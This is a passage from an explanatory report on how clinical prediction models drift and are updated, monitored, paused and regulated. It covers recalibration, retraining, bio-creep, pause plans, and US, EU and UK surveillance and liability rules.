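| Old risk | New risk if only the intercept changes (a = −0.7, b = 1) | New risk if both change (a = −0.7, b = 0.7) |
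|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 6% |
| 20% | 11% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 80% | 67% | 57% |

The patients stay in the same order in every column. AUC depends only on that order, so recalibration cannot improve it. If one patient has a true risk of 30% but a score of 10%, and another has a true risk of 10% but a score of 30%, no positive value of b will put them in the right order.

*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* updated a model that predicts complications after lung surgery, so that it would suit patients in China. Recalibration multiplied the weight of every input by about 1.34, and the AUC stayed at about 0.695. Re-estimating each weight separately raised the AUC only to 0.703, a difference that could be due to chance. It also made open-chest surgery lower the predicted risk instead of raising it. The IVF model in *External validation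 of models for predicting cumulative live birth* needed smaller weights, and recalibration multiplied them by about 0.74.

Recalibration can also change who gets an alert. If the threshold stays at 20%, the fully recalibrated model in the table flags only patients whose predicted risk was above about 27% before recalibration, so some patients who are about to deteriorate would lose their alert. For a model that only raises alerts, moving the threshold has the same effect as recalibrating. Recalibration matters more when doctors read the probability itself, as they do with ADNEX.

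If a model gets worse at ranking patients by risk, lowering the threshold can restore its sensitivity, but with many more false alarms. At the 10,000-patient hospital, sensitivity fell from 80% to 60% while the false positive rate stayed at 10%. If the scores of ill and stable patients follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of ill patients again would flag about 24% of stable patients, raising false alarms from 950 to about 2,300.

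### When retraining makes a model worse

Retraining can restore lost ranking ability because it re-estimates the weight of every input. It can also introduce new errors, especially when there are few recent patients to learn from. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested ways of updating a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. Without updates, the original model had an AUC of 0.603 from 2010 to 2015. Refitting it every three months on only the latest three months of data lowered the AUC to 0.570. The calibration slope fell from 0.79 to 0.02, which means the predictions were far too extreme.

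The researchers had to estimate 15 numbers from about 60 deaths in each quarter. When they added the previous seven quarters of data, the AUC recovered to 0.602 and the slope to 0.76. Recalibrating the intercept required estimating only one number and gave an AUC of 0.605 with a single quarter of data.

Recent data can also be misleading. A model retrained during a pandemic may fit conditions that soon disappear, as the Munich surgery model did after its developers included patients from the first wave. Treatment prompted by an earlier model can also distort the records, which caused the losses in Vaid's simulation. Guan and colleagues describe a study of hospital records in which repeated updates could raise the false positive rate while the AUC looked stable. In that study, retraining on the full history worked better than small updates on recent data.

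Updating a model can also erase what it had learned about rare diseases or small groups of patients, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If a condition affects one patient in 5,000, an update based on 5,000 visits has more than a one in three chance of including no examples of it. Developers can mix older cases into the new data or leave important parts of the model unchanged. They also need to test rare cases separately, because overall accuracy would hardly change if the model missed all of them.

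However, older data are not always safe to include. If a laboratory has switched to a more sensitive troponin test, training on years of results from the old test will pull the model back towards its old error. Developers have to judge how far back the records still describe current practice.

### Small losses that add up

Developers may accept an update that is slightly worse on one measure if it is better on another. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates how a chain of such updates can leave a model worse on every measure. This is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one before it.

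In the simulation, the approval rule allowed an update to lose up to 5 percentage points of sensitivity or specificity if the other measure improved. Each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two. When the rule compared each update only with the version before it, about nine updates passed. Each was acceptable under the rule, but together they lowered sensitivity from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. At the 10,000-patient hospital, that loss of sensitivity would mean about 36 more missed patients.

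When each update also had to pass a comparison with every earlier approved version, both measures stayed within about a point of where they started. In a second simulation, where the model improved at first and then alternately worsened and improved, comparing updates only with the original did not preserve the early gains. Later updates could lose them and still outperform the original. Sensitivity ended at 75%, compared with 80% under the stricter rules.

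Strict testing also delays good updates. In a third simulation, models improved steadily as data accumulated. Sensitivity averaged 92% over the whole period when every update went straight into use, but 82.5% under the strict rules, because confirming each improvement took time. Feng and colleagues mostly assumed that patients stayed the same, and the strict rules worked poorly when the best version kept changing. The results are still a good reason for hospitals to keep every approved version and retest them all on recent patients.

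### Scheduled, triggered and continuous updates

A hospital can update a model at fixed intervals, when monitoring detects a decline, or continuously as outcomes arrive. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compares nine retraining schedules with an unchanged model by replaying five years of visits to a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. The model gives each child's probability of admission, and the sum of these probabilities predicts how many beds the hospital will need that day.

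The hospital admitted about 38 children a day. The forecast was wrong by an average of 2.6 beds with weekly retraining, 2.7 with monthly retraining, 4.1 with yearly retraining and 7.7 with none. By 2024 the model that was never retrained was wrong by 10.6 beds, although its AUC had fallen only from 0.85 to 0.80. The researchers did not test recalibration alone, which might have corrected much of this error.

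Frequent retraining probably worked in Perth but failed for lung transplants because Perth had more data. The Perth hospital had more than 1,100 admissions a month and learned each child's outcome almost at once. Schnellinger and colleagues, who studied lung transplants, had 60 deaths a quarter and an outcome that takes a year to observe. They used each quarter's outcomes to update the model for the next quarter, which nobody could do in real time, so quarterly updates would probably work less well in practice than in their study.

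Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tested triggered updates on data from 1.74 million operations at VA hospitals. When their software detected that a model's calibration had worsened, it selected the recent patients for whom this was true. A statistical procedure then determined whether to leave the model alone, change the intercept, change both the intercept and slope, or fit a more flexible curve, favouring the mildest change that improved performance. Over ten years, the software recalibrated a model of deaths after surgery twice, a pneumonia model four times and a readmission model six times.

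These updates kept calibration stable, but the accuracy of the death and pneumonia models did not recover. The readmission model regained its accuracy but became less sensitive than at the start. A likely reason is that readmissions had become rarer, so recalibration lowered the scores while the threshold stayed the same.

Updating the pneumonia model improved its calibration more for men, who made up about 91% of patients, than for women. The model's accuracy had declined more for Black patients than for White patients, and updating helped both groups but did not close the gap. An update that passes a check on the whole population therefore also needs to be checked separately for each group.

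*Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* reports that the same procedure did well on a model that predicts kidney injury after heart catheterisation. Over six years, the procedure retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice, and its predictions were better calibrated than those of the original model or a model retrained every year.

In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022), Levy, Coppa and colleagues compared triggered and continuous updates to models that predicted whether hospital patients with COVID-19 would survive for 28 days. Conditions changed quickly, with survival rising from 77% among the earlier patients to 89% among the later ones. After every 500 new patients, the software checked the latest 2,000 and made a triggered update if predicted and observed survival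 differed by more than 3 percentage points on average. The table shows how one of the models, a logistic regression, performed on 25,677 later patients.

| Method | Average calibration error (percentage points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 11.6 | 0.759 |
| Triggered: intercept only | 1.7 | 0.754 |
| Triggered: intercept and slope | 1.5 | 0.756 |
| Triggered: all weights re-estimated | 1.8 | 0.756 |
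| Continuous: weights adjusted at every check | 2.4 | 0.758 |

Changing one number removed most of the error, and no method improved the AUC. Continuous updating did slightly worse than triggered recalibration, though all the patients came from one health system in New York. Updating can also make a model worse when nothing has changed. In the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, updated models were less well calibrated than an unchanged one when the outcome stayed equally common, but the unchanged model got steadily worse when the outcome became rarer.

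For most risk scores, triggered recalibration looks like the best default, with retraining kept for models that no longer rank patients well. Hospitals still need to check sensitivity and AUC regularly, because a trigger based only on calibration can miss a loss of ranking ability.

### Testing and releasing the change

A hospital can first run the new version alongside the old one, without showing staff the new scores, and compare the two versions' scores and accuracy for the same patients. Clinicians should also look at the patients who would gain or lose an alert, since the new version can be slightly better on average but worse for a few of them. The hospital can then switch the new version on in one ward before extending it to others, and tell staff if a familiar score now means something different.

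A hospital can return to an earlier model quickly only if someone has kept that model along with its threshold and settings. OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update because it still had the previous version. The old version must also still work, and it may not be able to process laboratory results if the hospital has changed a laboratory code since the last release.

### Finding people whom past errors affected

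Repairing a model does not help patients who have already been affected. To find them, the hospital has to use logs of alerts, inputs and software changes to work out when the problem began, then list everyone the model has assessed since. After a malfunction, it can rerun the old records, as Philips and TPP did, and pick out patients whose result would have crossed the threshold. After drift, it can rerun them through the updated model. A different score does not prove that the old one was wrong, so a clinician needs to review each record before anyone contacts the patient.

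The most urgent cases are those where treatment can still help. A person with an untreated irregular heartbeat may benefit from a call today. It is too late to treat sepsis that was missed three months ago, but the patient may need follow-up care and deserves an explanation. False alarms matter too, because someone may be taking a drug or waiting for an operation they do not need.

A central list of which patients staff have reached would help avoid the gap in the Philips recall, where telling patients was up to each doctor. The operator of an anonymous chatbot may have no way to contact users except through a notice in the app.

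### Whether to switch the model off

A model that has got worse can still be better than no model. After its sensitivity fell to 60%, the model at the 10,000-patient hospital gave 300 correct alerts and 950 false ones. If nine false alerts again cancel out one correct alert, its net benefit is about 194. That is down from 294 but well above zero, the net benefit of using no model.

This calculation leaves out how staff behave after years of relying on alerts. The next table uses invented rates and assumes, as before, that delay harms 10% of the patients staff overlook.

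| Situation | Patients who deteriorate without an alert | Share whom staff overlook | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened model stays on | 200 | 60% | 12 |
| Model off, staff still out of the habit of checking | 500 | 60% | 30 |
| Model off, staff back in the habit | 500 | 20% | 10 |

At these rates, withdrawal is slightly better in the long run but much worse at first. The true figure for the first weeks is probably below 30, because staff who know that the alerts have stopped will look harder. The evidence for this decision is thin, because the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether doctors lose skill at all, and the study of Michigan's pause in 2020 did not follow patients after the alerts stopped.

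The case for withdrawal is strongest when the model ranks patients little better than chance, when its errors are dangerous and hard to notice, or when a safer alternative is ready. The case is also stronger for a chatbot such as Tessa, because no professional checks its replies.

A hospital can switch off the alerts and keep the model running silently. It can then go on measuring the model's accuracy, and patients' outcomes will no longer reflect treatment that the alerts prompted.

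### What a pause plan should contain

A hospital should write its pause plan before launch, when nobody is under pressure. The plan should cover:

- **Authority:** who can pause the model, including at night and at weekends, and what evidence is enough.
- **Warning staff:** how every ward will learn that the alerts have stopped. A screen without alerts looks the same as a quiet day.
- **Replacement work:** which manual checks will take over and who will do them, such as the extra reading in breast screening.
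- **Patients already in the system:** who will review people whom the model assessed shortly before the pause.
- **Restarting:** what test result would allow the model back into use, who decides, and when the hospital will withdraw it for good if it has not passed.

Staff also need to practise working without the tool, for example on an occasional shift. The hospital could compare how many ill patients they find on those shifts and on ordinary ones to estimate how many more would be missed during a pause.

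## Who is responsible for watching

The maker, the hospital or care provider, the clinician and the regulator could each notice that a support model is getting worse. Each has duties, but none has everything it needs to detect a decline alone. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls the resulting gap an "accountability vacuum". The term means that the work of monitoring and correcting a model is not clearly assigned to anyone, or is assigned but not done, even where laws apply.

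### What each party can see

| Party | What it can see | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | How the model works, and complaints from many customers | Patients' outcomes, unless hospitals share them |
| Hospital or care provider | Its own patients' scores and outcomes | The model's code and training data |
| Clinician | One patient at a time, in detail | The pattern across patients |
| Regulator | Makers' applications and incident reports | Routine figures on accuracy |

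Suppose sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% at the 10,000-patient hospital, and one doctor looks after 200 of its patients in a year. About ten of them deteriorate. The model used to miss two of the ten and now misses four, which the doctor could easily put down to bad luck. Across the hospital, misses rise from 100 to 200, so the hospital could detect the change if someone counted them. If nobody does, the hospital can't report the drop to the maker, and neither of them can report it to the regulator.

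Official guidance nevertheless relies heavily on clinicians. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review a model's output before anyone acts on it. The paper calls this review a fragile safeguard because clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention. The experiments on automation bias support that view.

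### United States: plans for change, but little duty to look

A maker that wants to retrain or recalibrate an authorised device may need a new FDA review, which discourages updates. The FDA therefore lets makers seek approval for changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Under the current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. An earlier version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides the description of development and testing into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

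For instance, the maker of an AI tool that reads X-rays could plan to set a new threshold whenever an X-ray machine's software changes, and specify the test that each threshold must pass. The maker could then release the new threshold without submitting another application. The guidance is not binding, and a plan makes a decline in performance easier to fix but does not require the maker to fix it.

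US rules on detecting a decline are weaker. Hospitals, like makers, must report some incidents. A hospital must tell both the FDA and the maker about deaths linked to a device, and the maker about serious injuries, but reporting malfunctions is voluntary. Under these rules, a hospital that finds its model has lost a quarter of its sensitivity does not have to tell anyone unless it connects the loss to a death or serious injury. The FDA can order surveillance studies of some devices, but it does not generally require makers to keep measuring accuracy after launch.

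The FDA noted in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that makers test many AI devices mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked hospitals and companies what they measure, what prompts them to look more closely and how they respond when performance gets worse. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA stressed that the document was neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

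On 18 November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, a nonprofit that works on medical device safety, announced that the FDA had contracted it to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build the framework, which is meant to measure performance over time. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Schabacker did not give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of any hospitals. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI, and has begun to receive them. The framework could be more useful for detecting drift, which incident reports tend to miss.

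Some decision-support models fall outside the FDA's medical device rules. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians can be exempt if it does not analyse medical images or signals and if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A general-purpose chatbot may also fall outside the rules if its maker does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment. Unlike device makers, the makers of these products have no duty to report incidents to the FDA, so monitoring depends on the hospital, state law or a contract, such as the agreement behind Utah's acne pilot.

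The exemption for software that clinicians can check is poorly suited to drift. A doctor may see that a risk score uses age, pulse and a blood test, and agree that all three matter, but be unable to tell that their weights no longer suit today's patients.

### European Union: broader duties, some of them postponed

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to keep gathering evidence about a device for as long as it is in use. It counts a deterioration in performance as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. Makers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious ones if it could change the balance between the device's benefits and risks.

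This last duty is better suited to detecting drift than the American system of single reports, because it concerns a pattern across patients. But it still depends on staff noticing patients the AI missed and telling the maker.

The AI Act adds duties for hospitals. It places obligations on those who use AI systems as well as those who put them on the market, as *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* explains. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must monitor it in line with the maker's instructions and keep its logs. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk to health or safety, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities.

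Hospitals do not have to comply with these duties yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments were in force by late July 2026.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Stand-alone systems, including those that control access to essential services | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

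The dates come from Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. A formula that decides who receives public home care, like the one used in Arkansas, would probably belong in the second row.

Many older models will remain exempt from the Act's duties for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amending law also clarifies a grace period for existing systems. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those that public authorities use must comply by a final deadline. Makers therefore have a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even though old models have had the most time to drift.

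### United Kingdom: new rules for makers and proposals for the rest

Great Britain tightened its surveillance rules for all medical devices on 16 June 2025. Makers must now run a surveillance system throughout a device's life and report most serious incidents within 15 days instead of 30. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The British rules apply to makers, so they do not specify what a hospital or GP practice must do to monitor the models it uses.

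In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent commission to advise on AI in healthcare. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figure may not represent clinicians or patients in general.

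The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) lists the main ones:

- New models would first go into use under close supervision, like learner drivers, and gain fuller authorisation by performing well.
- AI devices would be subject to monitoring throughout their working life.
- The public could look up safety information about a particular device, including incidents.
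- The MHRA would have stronger powers of enforcement.

These are proposals, and the government said it would respond later. Staged authorisation would help most with underperformance, because it would show how a model performs in real use before many hospitals depend on it. Only the continued monitoring would catch drift that begins after full authorisation.

Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems for this monitoring. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), from HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, states that managing the safety of AI is not the responsibility of any one organisation. That is true of the whole system, but a particular task, such as counting missed patients each month, needs one named owner or it may not get done.

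### What hospitals do in practice

Paige Nong and colleagues, writing in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of those hospitals got them from the supplier of their electronic records. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% for bias. About a quarter of all US hospitals were therefore using models whose accuracy they had not checked locally. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to have checked.

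Results from a later federal survey look better. In 2024, about four in five hospitals with predictive AI reported some evaluation or monitoring after launch. Both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports, and a single check six weeks after launch would count the same as a control chart updated weekly.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance for hospitals. Its seven elements include continued monitoring of quality and confidential reporting of safety events. If accreditation came to depend on this guidance, hospitals would have a much stronger reason to follow it.

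In November 2026, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) described a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. None of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the model after launch, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil does not say who wrote the review or which journal published it, so it is hard to check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as formal oversight.

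The finding is also narrower than the article's headline, because a hospital may have oversight that a study doesn't mention. Some hospitals do watch their models. The Mayo Clinic team checks its palliative care model twice a week, and a committee at Michigan switched off Epic's sepsis model after nurses complained. A fairer reading is that researchers seldom describe who looks after a model once a project ends. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* that hospitals vary in their capacity to monitor and that evidence from live monitoring is limited.

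### Local or central monitoring

Specialists disagree about how much of this work each hospital should do. In *Nature Medicine* in 2023, Alexey Youssef and colleagues argued that hospitals should test models repeatedly on their own patients instead of relying on validation done elsewhere. In *JAMA* in 2024, Nigam Shah and colleagues proposed a national network of laboratories to evaluate models for many hospitals. The two positions are less opposed than they look, since Shah and Michael Pencina co-wrote both articles.

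The argument for local testing is that hospitals differ. The second Epic sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different health systems, and a broken data feed may affect only one site. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, similarly warns buyers not to treat authorisation as sufficient evidence that a model is safe or fair in their own setting.

The argument for central testing is mostly about staff time and patient numbers. The Mayo team's routine checks take about 9 to 17 hours a year, not counting the time spent building the system and repairing faults. Finding missed patients takes far more work. To notice a doubling of misses, staff at the 10,000-patient hospital would have to read 710 unflagged records. At ten minutes each, that would take nearly 120 hours for one check of one model. Staff at a hospital a tenth of the size would have to read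 the same number, which is about four-fifths of the records its model leaves unflagged in a year.

Pooling data would spare small hospitals much of this, but it works only for some kinds of decline. Suppose ten small hospitals use the same model, each has 50 patients a year who deteriorate, and staff eventually identify them all. The formula used earlier for a fall in sensitivity gives these times for an 80% chance of detecting it:

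| What happens | Hospital tests alone | Ten hospitals pool their results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% at all ten | About 26 months | Under 3 months |
| Sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% at one | About 7 months | About 5 years |

Pooling data across hospitals makes it much faster to detect a problem that affects every site, such as a faulty update or a new treatment. Detecting a fault at one hospital is much slower, because the overall sensitivity drops only from 80% to 78%. A central body could reduce this problem by charting each hospital separately as well as together, but small sites would still have few cases. Local staff would also have to find out why a chart had changed.

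It makes sense for hospitals to check data feeds and alert counts, and for a shared body to measure accuracy and warn every user of a model when one site finds a fault. Makers could run this service, since they already deal with every customer, but they have a commercial interest in good results, so an independent body would be more credible. That body would need funding, and Harvey (2026) argues in *Sharp focus* that monitoring after authorisation will benefit patients only if governments enforce and fund it.

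Small clinics, care homes and charities are in the weakest position, because many have no data team. NEDA said it had not known that its chatbot could generate new text. A contract can at least require the supplier to announce every change and provide accuracy figures, though providers in poorer countries may have less bargaining power. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, warns that US clearance often allows devices to be used in low- and middle-income countries without any local validation.

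### Who can switch a model off

A clinician can usually disregard one output, but that does not protect the next patient. Schabacker urged hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has authority to intervene. Health Data Management separates three decisions: overriding the model for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into use.

Different people should decide when to override, suspend and restart a model. The clinician in the room has to be able to override it immediately. One named person on duty should be able to suspend it when a data feed breaks, because a committee may not meet for weeks. Restarting it can wait until several people have examined the evidence. Deciding whether to suspend a model for suspected drift is harder, because a model that has got worse may still be better than none.

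*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* proposes that every model have a named clinical owner and that the hospital keep its own record of which version is running. Suppliers could provide updates, but the hospital would remain responsible for authorising the model's use. If a supplier changes a model remotely, a hospital without this record may not know which version it is suspending or which one to restore.

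Makers and regulators can stop a model everywhere. A company can recall a faulty device or withdraw an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The FDA can order a recall when a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, although companies start most recalls themselves. A slow decline at one hospital is unlikely to meet that standard, so the hospital will normally have to decide whether to stop using the model. In the EU, the AI Act will make this a legal duty when its postponed rules apply.

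### Who answers for harm

*AI in healthcare*, a commentary by the law firm Browne Jacobson, reports that an expert taskforce on UK law has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. A model therefore cannot be sued, and responsibility must fall on a person or an organisation. A clinician may be liable for careless treatment, a hospital for choosing or maintaining a tool carelessly, and a maker for a defective product.

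On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, published a framework that divides responsibility among these three. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover another's losses. A hospital that signs one may have to pay for a fault in the maker's product. The AMA has an obvious interest in moving liability away from doctors, but it has a good case on drift, because a doctor who sees one patient at a time cannot be expected to detect it.

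Drift makes causation particularly hard for injured patients to prove. In a negligence case, the patient usually has to show that the failure more likely than not caused the injury. When a decline doubles the number of misses, as at the 10,000-patient hospital, the chance that it caused any one of them is 50%, just short of that standard. All 200 missed patients could lose in court even though the decline caused half of the misses. Logs might help some of them, for example if an update caused the decline and the logs show that the older version would have flagged the patient.

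A new EU Product Liability Directive could make such claims easier. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while earlier ones remain under the old rules. A maker can be liable for a defect caused by an update, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

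None of these routes helps a patient who does not know that a model was involved. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that patients often receive care shaped by AI without being clearly told, and that there is no settled standard for what to tell them. A patient whose sepsis the model failed to flag may know only that treatment came late. Unless the hospital finds such patients and tells them, they have no reason to ask for the logs.
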